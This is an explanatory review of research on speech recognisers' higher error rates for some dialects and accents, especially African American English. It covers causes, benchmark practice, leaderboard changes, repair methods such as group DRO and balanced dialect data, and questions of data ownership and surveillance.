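Researchers who train their own recognisers know what is in the training data. In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) trained one system of the older type and one end-to-end system on the same 423 hours of Dutch, all of it from the Netherlands. They tested both on speakers from four regions of the Netherlands and from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

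Flemish speakers generally had the most errors, as expected if missing training data caused the gap. The average difference in WER between the regions with the most and fewest errors was 13 points in the older system and 15 in the end-to-end one when people read aloud, and 17 and 18 points when they talked to a computer. The researchers trained the Mandarin systems on 680 hours of speech from seven regions of China. Speakers from the Min region had a character error rate 2 to 3 points higher than those from the Gan region, who had the fewest errors. That is a large difference for systems with an overall rate of about 3 percent.

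Feng and colleagues expected that if pronunciation caused these gaps, errors would fall on different sounds for different groups. They listed the five sounds with the highest error rates for each group and found that the lists were similar. Errors were unusually common on two Dutch vowels for Flemish speakers and on "s" for speakers from Min, but they concluded that pronunciation explains only a fraction of the gaps. They suggest that intonation, speaking rate and word choice may also contribute. Their method could miss some effects of pronunciation, because an accent that raised the error rate on every sound by a similar amount would leave the list of the five worst sounds unchanged.

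The amount of speech from each group did not predict the gender gap either. The Dutch training data had 230 hours of speech from men and 193 from women, yet the end-to-end system made more errors on male teenagers and older men than on female speakers of the same age. The Mandarin data had more speech from women than from men, but the error rates for men and women were about the same. The amount of data better predicted errors on individual sounds, since both systems tended to do worse on sounds that were rare in the training data.

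The design of the system also affected the size of the gap. When teenagers read aloud, the regional gap was 16 points in the older system and 21 in the end-to-end one, although both were trained on the same recordings. Training data can still be the main cause of such a gap.

### Changing only the mix of speakers

To prove that unequal representation causes unequal error, researchers would need to train the same recogniser several times and change only the mix of speakers, for example using 1, 10 and 50 percent AAE. The total hours, recording equipment, topics and transcription rules would have to stay the same. The researchers would then test each version on new speakers of both dialects, again with the same equipment. If the gap shrank as the share of AAE rose, the mix of speakers would be a cause, and the size of the change would show how much it matters. Any gap left at equal shares would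 need another explanation.

None of these studies did that, and no such experiment seems to have been published for AAE. Fine-tuning studies come closest. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) trained Whisper further on groups that recognisers often transcribe poorly. The WER fell by 81 percent for native Dutch children, 72 percent for non-native children, 67 percent for non-native adults and 65 percent for older native speakers. Training on a group's speech can therefore help that group a lot. But the extra training also exposed the model to one collection's recording conditions and transcription style, so the result does not isolate the effect of the speakers. Balancing the speakers may not be enough either, since the balanced training set for Irish still left some dialects with more errors than others.

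The evidence that AAE pronunciation and grammar lead to errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that a shortage of AAE in the training data explains those errors. A proper experiment would be difficult partly because recordings are scarce. CORAAL has about 160 hours, compared with 960 in LibriSpeech, and researchers would also need interviews with speakers of Mainstream US English recorded on the same equipment. They could use fewer hours if they started from a model such as wav2vec 2.0 and varied only the transcribed recordings. But the model would already have been trained on untranscribed speech with its own mix of dialects, so the experiment would measure only part of the effect of the training data.

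## Whether newer and larger systems close the gap

Since the 2020 audit, developers have built much larger recognisers and trained them on far more speech. If that alone closed the error gaps, nobody would need to recruit speakers of AAE or give their recordings extra weight in training.

There are good reasons to think newer and larger systems might close the gap. A group with too little speech to learn from in a small collection may have enough in a large one, even if its share stays the same. Half a percent of LibriSpeech's 960 hours is less than 5 hours, while half a percent of the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper is 3,400. A larger network may also detect fainter clues to a speaker's dialect, and in the invented "col'" example such clues cut the smaller group's error from 80 to 20 percent. The difference between two groups' error rates also can't exceed the higher of the two, so a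 recogniser that made almost no errors for either group would have almost no gap in percentage points.

### Fewer errors for nearly everyone

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models of three designs. One was a version of wav2vec 2.0 with no language model, three were versions of Whisper, and five joined an audio encoder to a large language model. The table gives WERs in percent for ethnic groups in Fair-Speech and for accents in Common Voice.

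| System | White | Black | Difference (points) | US accent | Indian accent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| Whisper small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 17.6 | 6.1 |
| Whisper medium | 9.8 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 10.0 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
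| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 |

The larger Qwen3-ASR made 80 percent fewer errors on Black speakers' speech than wav2vec 2.0 did, and fewer than any version of Whisper made on white speakers' speech. The difference between the two groups shrank from 15.3 to 5.7 points, although the ratio of Black speakers' errors to white speakers' errors rose from 1.6 to 3.0 because white speakers' errors fell by a larger percentage.

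Larger versions of Whisper reduced the difference in word error rate between Black and white speakers from 8.1 percentage points to 0.8, which Ginjala and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. But white speakers had unusually high error rates on Whisper. Asian speakers, the best-served group, had a word error rate of 3.3 percent on the largest version, and the rate for Black speakers was still three times as high. Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups on all nine models.

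The largest Whisper model, large-v3, did worse on Indian accents than the smallest. About half of its errors were words that nobody had said. For example, it turned a sentence about "rank and file officers" into "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Large-v3 was also released later than the other two Whisper models, so size may not be the only difference. The larger version of IBM's Granite-Speech also made more errors than the smaller one on both US and Indian accents.

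Background noise can reopen a nearly closed gap between accents. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on recordings paired with still pictures of faces. With clean sound, the word error rate (WER) was 9.8 percent for Indian accents and 8.2 percent for US accents. With noise, the rates rose to 38.0 and 24.1 percent, respectively. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise to Common Voice, the larger Qwen3-ASR's WER rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones.

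A huge training set can also fail a variety almost completely. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), the large version of Whisper had a WER of 89 percent on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole. After further training on Patois, a smaller version had a WER of 30 percent. The researchers behind that result, Madden and colleagues, fitted the formula

WER = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

where M is the size of the model and D the amount of data. *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps more than a larger model, but the exponents are nearly equal. Doubling the data cuts the WER by 17 percent, and doubling the model cuts it by 16 percent.

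### Sixteen systems over four years

The table does not list models in order of release. To look for a trend over time, Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual ASR. They considered 39 collections of accented English and kept four, rejecting the others for reasons such as missing accent labels or a lack of native speakers for comparison. They divided the four into eight datasets, none of which the systems' developers had used in their own tests.

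In the Speech Accent Archive, every speaker reads a passage that begins "Please call Stella". In L2-Arctic, speakers of six other languages read English sentences and, in a separate part, describe pictures. ALLSSTAR supplies four datasets of university students reading from *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of simple sentences. OpenSLR83 covers accents of Britain and Ireland.

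For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues subtracted the WER for the standard accent from the WER for the accent with the highest average WER. The standard was Southern British English in OpenSLR83 and Mainstream US English in the other datasets. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English in OpenSLR83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English in the readings from *The Little Prince*.

They then correlated the size of the gap with the order of release. On this scale, −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The decline was statistically significant in only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and L2-Arctic's read sentences (−0.60). Even in L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese English had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew with each of the most recent releases, and Omnilingual ASR's gap was back at the four-year average.

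Metzger and colleagues also measured how much worse things got when a later system did worse than an earlier one. If WERᵢ is the error rate of the i-th system to come out, the change from system j to a later system i is

d(j → i) = WERᵢ − WERⱼ

The mean degradation is the average of d over only the pairs in which it is positive. Suppose four successive systems have WERs of 20, 12, 30 and 15 percent on some accent. WER increases in three of the six pairs: from 20 to 30, from 12 to 30 and from 12 to 15. The mean degradation is (10 + 18 + 3)/3, or 10.3 points.

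| Dataset | Accent with the highest average WER | Mean degradation (points) | Mean degradation, standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
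| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. In the Speech Accent Archive, the first version of Whisper did badly on American speakers too.

The worst case was a 65-point increase for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, on the second sentence list. It occurred between the second large version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta released five months later. In the Speech Accent Archive, MMS transcribed a Korean speaker's "please call Stella, ask her" as "please costella escr".

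### Problems with the comparison

Choosing the accent with the highest average WER makes a large gap likely. ALLSSTAR has only about five speakers for each foreign accent, so a few unusual voices may put an accent last. One system that does very badly on an accent can also raise its average enough to get it chosen. It would have been safer to identify the worst-served group from one set of speakers and measure the gap on another. The unscripted part of L2-Arctic provides even weaker evidence. It compares 22 recordings of second-language speakers with a single American recording made by one of the researchers.

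Mean degradation also tends to be larger where errors are more common. Suppose the four systems in the example had WERs of 5, 3, 7.5 and 3.75 percent on the standard accent, a quarter of their rates on the other accent. Mean degradation would be 2.6 points on the standard accent and 10.3 on the other, even though each new system changed both accents' errors by the same proportion. The differences in the table could therefore arise even if developers protected no accent more than another. But people with the less familiar accent would still see larger swings from one system to the next.

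Many of the systems also had different purposes. Meta built MMS to transcribe more than a thousand languages. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM, which accounts for four of the 16 systems, to reproduce Whisper with public data. Neither project set out to improve on Whisper's English transcription, and anyone who preferred Whisper could keep using it. Metzger and colleagues reply that researchers routinely compare systems built under different conditions by their error rates. The 65-point increase is a danger for someone whose app switches from Whisper to MMS, but it is not evidence that the best available recogniser got worse.

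The study could also have missed a modest decline. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about −0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant. Still, a decline steep enough to close the gaps soon should have shown up in more than two datasets.

The evidence for AAE is indirect. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language, while AAE speakers grew up with it. In seven of the eight datasets, people read aloud, so they could not use grammar such as the null copula, which Mojarad and Tang found raised error rates in both larger and smaller models. The comparison also ends in November 2025, before Qwen3-ASR and other newer models were released.

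### Benchmarks as an unstated policy

Metzger and colleagues trace the uneven progress to benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare systems. They can rerun a benchmark after every change to check that nothing has broken, as programmers do with regression tests. The reports on MMS and OWSM acknowledge that Whisper did better on some standard benchmarks, so the developers knew where their systems did worse, but they had no such check for Nkore English.

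The developers' reports on the 16 systems contain 61 evaluations, counting each use of a dataset separately. Only 12 used a dataset designed to cover several accents, and none of those 12 were in the reports on MMS, Omnilingual ASR or Microsoft's WavLM. By contrast, developers tested Mainstream US English in audiobooks, lectures and telephone calls. Only OpenAI's report on Whisper used CORAAL, which Metzger and colleagues do not count among the 12.

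An average can hide accented speech even when a test includes it. Take VoxPopuli, with its 29 hours of accented English out of 1,800. Suppose a new system's WER rises by 20 points on those hours and stays the same on the rest. If everyone speaks at about the same rate, the overall WER rises by

20 × 29/1,800 ≈ 0.3 points

An improvement of a third of a point on the other hours would cancel it out. OpenAI reduced this problem for Whisper by separately reporting its results on the English part of VoxPopuli.

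Metzger and colleagues describe the choice of benchmarks as a language policy, although no publisher, regulator or professional body has set rules about which varieties to test. They build on *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022), which applied the term "language managers" to developers. In research on language policy, the term refers to people or institutions with the power to influence which language others use, such as the Oakland school board. Markl and McNulty argued that having no official policy often serves only to "reinforce the power and hegemony of prestige varieties". Unlike a school board, a developer can set a language policy without realising it, by downloading the same test sets as everyone else.

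This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The largest increases in error came from MMS, whose developers had used no multi-accent dataset. But NVIDIA used three such datasets for Canary-Qwen, and that system still transcribed a Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". If benchmarks drive progress, adding more accents to an influential benchmark should gradually narrow the gaps.

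### Accuracy by accent in 2026

AI company Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard has begun adding accents. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 86 systems as of its March 2026 update. Cohere's Transcribe ranked first, with an average WER of 5.4 percent on eight sets of short recordings, compared with 7.4 percent for Whisper large-v3. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) notes that North American and British English dominate the public datasets used for the ranking.

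*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes how Hugging Face added about 30 hours of recordings in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents to its speech recognition leaderboard in May 2026. The company keeps the recordings private so that developers cannot train on them. The leaderboard gives each system one average for American accents and another for all the others. Hugging Face publishes no score for any single accent because developers might then tune their systems to it. The default ranking excludes the new recordings, but visitors can choose to include them.

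Averaging the accents together hides much of the variation between them. Two of the six non-American datasets are Indian, so if a system's WER rose by 9 points on both, its non-American average would rise by only 3. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) warns that comparing standard American speech with other regional accents mixes easy native accents with harder non-native speech. It found that the gap between native and non-native speakers was 2.2 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe and 8.0 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Universal-3 Pro and the second version of Scribe are less than half a point apart on the leaderboard's short recordings.

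The leaderboard has since grown. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes new test sets for Indian English and Hindi, with 4,888 speakers in total. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, November 2026) announces two more varieties.

Accuracy still varied widely by accent in other tests from 2026. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers 14 accents of English, and several systems had error rates more than 10 points higher on their worst accent than on their best. Error rates were consistently higher for Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents than for Australian and general American ones. A lower average error rate did not always mean a smaller gap. NVIDIA's Parakeet V3 had a lower average WER than its Canary-1B (9.2 percent versus 11.2 percent) but a larger relative gap between its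 best and worst accents (48 percent versus 26 percent).

Current figures for AAE are scarcer. The leaderboard's ranking for long recordings includes CORAAL, whose licence bars commercial use, so companies are less likely to have trained on it. But Srivastav and colleagues report only an average over CORAAL and three collections of business calls and talks. The best system, the second version of Scribe, averaged a WER of 7.3 percent. Even a separate score for CORAAL would not measure the gap, because the leaderboard has no comparable interviews with speakers of Mainstream US English.

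The five recognisers that Mojarad and Tang tested on AAE in 2026 were all small or several years old. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 audit, which compared matched interviews, on the leading systems of 2026. The closest substitute is the Fair-Speech test by Ginjala and colleagues, in which the most accurate model made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. That test used prompted speech and grouped people by ethnicity instead of dialect, so the gap in conversational AAE could be larger or smaller.

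## Attempts to repair the gap

Newer and larger systems still make more errors for some speakers than for others, so developers have tried to reduce errors for the speakers their systems serve worst. They can add recordings of those speakers to the training data, give the network each speaker's group as an input, or replace the average loss with one that gives small groups more weight.

### Finding poorly served customers

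A company that sells a voice assistant usually doesn't know its customers' race or dialect, so it has to find out whose speech the assistant gets wrong most often. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this at Amazon in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022).

One method relied on location. Researchers looked for ZIP codes where at least 75 percent of residents belonged to a single census category, and chose the category for which the speech recogniser was least confident in its transcripts. That category, which they do not name, covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and about 1 percent of the recordings.

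The other used software to sort speakers into 50 clusters by how similar they sounded, and Amazon's researchers picked the 10 percent of clusters with the lowest confidence. The WER was 65 percent higher in these clusters than in the rest, while the gap for the chosen ZIP codes was 42 percent. The chosen clusters also covered ten times as many speakers as the ZIP codes. But choosing clusters by low confidence makes a large gap likely, and the researchers did not investigate what the speakers had in common, which could have been a dialect, an age group or a cold.

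Recordings from the chosen ZIP codes were also harder for people to transcribe. When three people independently transcribed the same recording, all three disagreed 26 percent of the time for these ZIP codes and 17 percent elsewhere. Some of the measured errors may therefore come from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

Dheram and colleagues then tried two ways to repair the gap for speakers in these ZIP codes. In one, they used a stronger recogniser to transcribe extra recordings from those areas for training. In the other, they gave the network an extra input that marked whether the speaker was in one of these ZIP codes.

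| Version | ZIP codes' share of training data | Change in their WER | Change in everyone else's WER | How much higher their WER was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | | | 56.3% |
| Extra recordings | 9% | −5% | +1.6% | 46.2% |
| Group as an input | 0.8% | −10% | +1.6% | 38.5% |
| Both | 9% | −9% | +1.6% | 40.0% |

Telling the network each speaker's group reduced errors twice as much as multiplying the smaller group's share of the data by eleven. This is what we would expect if the larger group had been outvoting the smaller one, as in the invented "col'" example. But the extra recordings were grouped by ZIP code, which is a poor guide to how someone talks. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by sound, it assigned only 40 percent of those recordings to the group their ZIP code implied. They suspect this is why the two repairs worked no better together.

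The gap narrowed partly because everyone else made more errors. Without that increase, the extra recordings would have reduced the gap to about 48.5 percent instead of 46.2.

### Selecting recordings by dialect

Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, trained a classifier to score how likely a recording was to be in AAE from the audio itself. They started with a large network already trained on YouTube audio in many languages, then trained it further on about 20 hours of CORAAL, 23 hours of AAE and 18 hours of mainstream speech from YouTube, and American recordings from Common Voice.

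Next they ran the classifier on untranscribed voice searches from the 70 largest metropolitan areas and from parts of the South where AAE is common. It selected about 8.4 million searches, or 1.8 percent of the untranscribed data. A larger recogniser transcribed them, and the researchers used the transcripts to further train a smaller recogniser.

| Test set | WER, AAE | WER, mainstream | How much higher AAE's WER was |
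|---|---|---|---|
| South, before | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| South, after | 6.0% | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| 70 metropolitan areas, before | 6.6% | 4.3% | 53.5% |
| 70 metropolitan areas, after | 6.4% | 4.4% | 45.4% |

On the southern test set, the WER for AAE fell by 7.7 percent and the disparity fell by 38.9 percent. Both figures describe the same half-point improvement, but the second is much larger because the two dialects were initially only 1.3 points apart. On the metropolitan set, the disparity fell by 15.1 percent. The system also made fewer errors on short phrases that occurred in both dialects, so it had improved at more than predicting words.

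Training on the southern searches alone reduced the disparity further, to 10.9 percent. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that location helps to select good data. But this version had a WER of 6.1 percent for AAE and 5.5 percent for mainstream speech, both higher than in the version trained on all the selected searches. The disparity was smaller because the WER rose more for mainstream speech than for AAE.

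The same classifier chose the test recordings, so the results give little information about AAE speakers whom it misses. In a check on 100 searches, it found 95 percent of those that people had labelled as AAE, but only 31 percent in the full labelled set. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on recordings selected another way.

Google and Amazon both used machine transcripts for the extra training data. These transcripts are cheap, but they can pass on the transcribing system's errors, such as adding "is" to "he a pastor".

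### Fine-tuning for tutors

Fine-tuning needs far less data than these projects used. In *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning with a non-profit that provides online mathematics tutoring to American schools. Whisper transcribes the lessons, and a second program looks for useful teaching moves, such as asking a student to explain an answer. Tutors and their coaches see how often each tutor makes these moves.

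The researchers compared 12,572 utterances from 18 Black and 16 white tutors, about 12 hours in all. They matched the two sets for the tutors' pronouns and approximate age, utterance length, and background noise. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors.

In a matched set of 7,292 utterances from 13 Black and 13 white tutors, trained coders found teaching moves in 27.1 percent of the Black tutors' utterances and 23.3 percent of the white tutors'. The program found them in 25.5 and 22.2 percent when it worked from human transcripts. When it worked from Whisper's transcripts, it found them in 20.2 and 19.8 percent, so the Black tutors' higher rate almost disappeared.

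Ezema and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances each from Black tutors and white tutors. They report the scoring program's accuracy as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the program misses moves or raises false alarms.

| Measure | Black tutors, before | Black tutors, after | White tutors, before | White tutors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's WER | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
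| F1 score of the scoring program | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

After fine-tuning, Black tutors' WER was 26 percent higher than white tutors', down from 37 percent. The F1 score for Black tutors was 0.66 with human transcripts, so fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss caused by Whisper's errors. The odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, down from 1.50. With human transcripts the ratio was 1.31, so Whisper may not be the only source of the remaining difference, but with 26 tutors these estimates are rough.

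White tutors also had fewer transcription errors after fine-tuning. On a related measure of error, the improvement was not significantly larger for Black tutors, so the narrowing of the gap may be partly due to chance. The researchers kept the test utterances out of the training data, but the same tutors may appear in both sets.

They also tried leaving Whisper unchanged and training the scoring program on its flawed transcripts. This raised the F1 score for Black tutors by only 0.01 and lowered it for white tutors by 0.03. The gap narrowed mainly because the program got worse for white tutors.

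### Training on the worst-served group

Ordinary training weights each group's loss by its share of the data, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks only at the group with the highest loss. If L₁ to L_G are the average losses of groups 1 to G, its objective is

minimise max(L₁, …, L_G)

Under group DRO, a group that supplies 1 percent of the recordings can determine what the network learns. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q, starts with equal weights, and updates them as it goes:

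new q_g = q_g e^(ηL_g) / (q₁e^(ηL₁) + … + q_G e^(ηL_G))

The groups with the highest losses gain weight, and η sets how quickly. The network then adjusts to reduce the weighted loss.

In the "col'" example, a network that cannot tell the groups apart gives "cold" a probability of 0.0495 under ordinary training. Group A's loss is then 0.08 and group B's is 2.41. Group DRO raises the probability to 0.5, where both losses are 0.69. The recogniser now rates "cold" and "coal" as equally likely. If it guesses between them, group B's error falls from 80 to 50 percent, while group A's rises from 1 to 50 percent.

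A network that can tell the groups apart avoids this trade-off, but group DRO still doesn't reward lowering A's loss below 0.50. A's loss could be as low as 0.06, but B's can't go below 0.50 because B's speakers sometimes mean "coal", so B would still be the worst-served group.

Real speech produces the same problem. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on sets of six languages and treated each language as a group. They used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was one of the languages the systems recognised best.

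They compared the methods in 14 settings that differed in languages, amount of data and pretrained model. Group DRO raised the average character error rate in all 14. In seven, it even raised the error rate of the worst-served language. In one of those, the rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9 to 105.4 percent.

Bartelds and colleagues fixed much of this with two changes. They calculated each group's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio, and they replaced ηL_g in the formula with ηL_g/(q_g + α), where α is a constant they chose. A group that already has a large weight now gains more slowly, so it can't dominate training. With these changes, the error rate for Cantonese in the same setting was 48.1 percent. The worst-served language did better than under ordinary training in all 14 settings, by up to 47 percent, and the average improved in 13. Speakers of the best-served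 languages lost little. Dialects of one language may be harder to serve together, as the "col'" example suggests.

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) used accents as the groups. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of Whisper and of Meta's SeamlessM4T on conversations in 26 accents of English. Their training objective adds together the average loss, the group DRO loss, a penalty for overconfident predictions, and a penalty for relying on patterns that do not hold across groups.

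| Training | Whisper large, mean WER | Whisper large, gap (points) | SeamlessM4T large, mean WER | SeamlessM4T large, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 | 65.3% | 52.7 |
| Average loss | 26.7% | 30.1 | 29.4% | 43.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 28.1% | 36.0 |
| Combined objective | 24.1% | 30.8 | 27.1% | 37.6 |

The mean word error rate (WER) counts every accent equally, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest WER for any accent. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning with the average loss. Compared with the average loss, Group DRO alone raised the mean WER on all five sizes of Whisper but lowered it on both sizes of SeamlessM4T.

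The combined objective lowered the mean WER on every size of Whisper, but on four of the five sizes it left a larger gap between the best- and worst-served accents than the average loss did. Swain and colleagues conclude that the combined objective makes recognition fairer, but whether it does depends on how fairness is measured.

### Equal hours of Irish

Giving each dialect the same amount of training data seems a simpler repair. Irish is a good test because it has three main dialects (Ulster, Connacht and Munster) and no standard spoken form. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 12 mixtures of the three dialects. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for speakers of each dialect after fine-tuning on nine of these mixtures.

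| Training data | Total hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 11 hours each | 37.5 | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| No Ulster | 37.9 | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| No Connacht | 36.7 | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| No Munster | 37.2 | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |
| Equal, 16 hours each | 53.5 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 30 more hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 30 more hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
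| 30 more hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Equal, 46 hours each | 143.5 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

All the mixtures also include about five hours of non-native speech. In the first four rows, the total stays almost the same while the mix of dialects changes, which is close to the experiment that nobody seems to have published for AAE. Without any Ulster recordings, the WER rose by 13 points for Ulster speakers and changed by less than 2 for speakers of the other two dialects, so for Irish, leaving a dialect out of the training data does cause errors for its speakers.

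Yet balancing the hours did not make accuracy equal across dialects. Ulster speakers had the most errors in all three balanced sets. With 46 hours of each dialect, their word error rate was still 6.3 points higher than that of Munster speakers.

One reason is that a dialect can benefit from recordings of its neighbours. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and its speakers did slightly better with 30 more hours of Munster speech than with 30 more hours of their own dialect. Munster recordings therefore serve two dialects fairly well, whereas Ulster speakers gained much more from Ulster recordings than from any others. This does not explain why Munster speakers had the fewest errors, since they also gained most from their own dialect. Differences between the recordings may have contributed.

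Lonergan and colleagues suggest collecting more speech from Ulster than from the other regions. In their experiment, adding 30 hours of Ulster speech narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster from 6.7 to 5.2 points. It also gave a lower overall word error rate than adding the same amount of Connacht or Munster speech.

Such recordings can be hard to find. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) describes a synthetic Irish voice whose training data included 8,451 clips closest to Munster pronunciation and only 229 closest to Ulster. Further training on the Ulster clips made the voice worse without making it sound more like Ulster Irish. The paper attributes this to the shortage of recordings, which a better algorithm would not fix.

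### Recording AAE at Howard University

*A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) reports that many Black customers change how they speak to voice assistants so that the software will understand them. Recordings from Google's products therefore contain little natural African American English for a classifier to find. Google decided to fund new recordings by Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C.

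The project held community events with discussions of AI and privacy, then invited people to take part. More than 530 African Americans answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks and received up to $599 each, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech*. A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. In 2025, Howard University announced that the collection contained over 600 hours of speech from 32 states, nearly four times as much as CORAAL. The announcement gives no results from a speech recogniser trained on the collection.

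Howard owns the recordings and controls who may use them. Google has a licence to use them commercially. At first, the only others who can apply for access are researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and they need a specific project. Howard will consider outside applicants later.

Other collections have different terms. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) reports that speakers in the conversations Swain and colleagues used received £10 for every 15 minutes and agreed to public release of their recordings and demographic details. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a project whose contributors can withdraw their consent. *Swivuriso* (2025), on a collection of South African speech, mentions safeguards against voice cloning and biometric profiling. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of earlier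 research, found that community control over such data remains underdeveloped.

### Surveillance and control

Some people may not want machines to understand their dialect better. A speech recogniser that takes dictation can also transcribe prison phone calls, and accurate transcripts make thousands of hours of calls searchable. A landlord or employer could also use a dialect classifier to screen callers by race. David Green, an expert on AAE at Howard, told Heldreth that the dialect is specific to a community and "not something people always want to share".

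One reply is that poor recognition gives people little protection. A prison can still monitor calls with inaccurate software, which would put speakers of AAE at greater risk of suspicion over words they never said. But accurate software would make monitoring cheaper and more useful, so more institutions might adopt it. Legal limits on recording and searching calls would protect people better than transcription errors do.

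Another approach is to give communities control over the recordings. Howard can refuse a licence to a surveillance company, which no one can do with a public corpus. It has less control over what Google's customers do with a recogniser Google has trained on the data, unless the licence limits those uses. Neither Howard's nor Google's announcement mentions such a limit. The right to withdraw also has only a partial effect, because deleting a recording keeps it out of future training but does not remove what an existing model learned from it.

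Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check commercial systems. Koenecke and colleagues could carry out their 2020 audit because CORAAL was public.

### Results on new speakers and recordings

A repair is of limited use if it works only on recordings like those used for tuning. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Whisper, for example, improved on CORAAL but did much worse on the Princeville documentary.

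In *Gumbel-BEARD*, Wang, Shankar and colleagues (2026) got better results with a stricter division of CORAAL. They fine-tuned Whisper on 137 hours from six sets of interviews and tested it on people from Valdosta, Georgia, which was not in the training data. The WER fell from 18.7 to 11.7 percent for a small version of Whisper and from 17.1 to 9.8 percent for a medium one. When they first trained the encoder on the same recordings without transcripts, the rates fell further, to 11.0 and 9.3 percent.

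This is good evidence that fine-tuning can help AAE speakers who were not in the training data. But the Valdosta transcripts follow the same transcription rules as the training transcripts. Heuser and colleagues found that using a different human transcript of CORAAL could change a recogniser's WER by about 5 points, so a large part of the 7-point fall could come from learning CORAAL's transcription style. Wang and colleagues tested no speakers of Mainstream US English, so their results do not show whether the gap narrowed.

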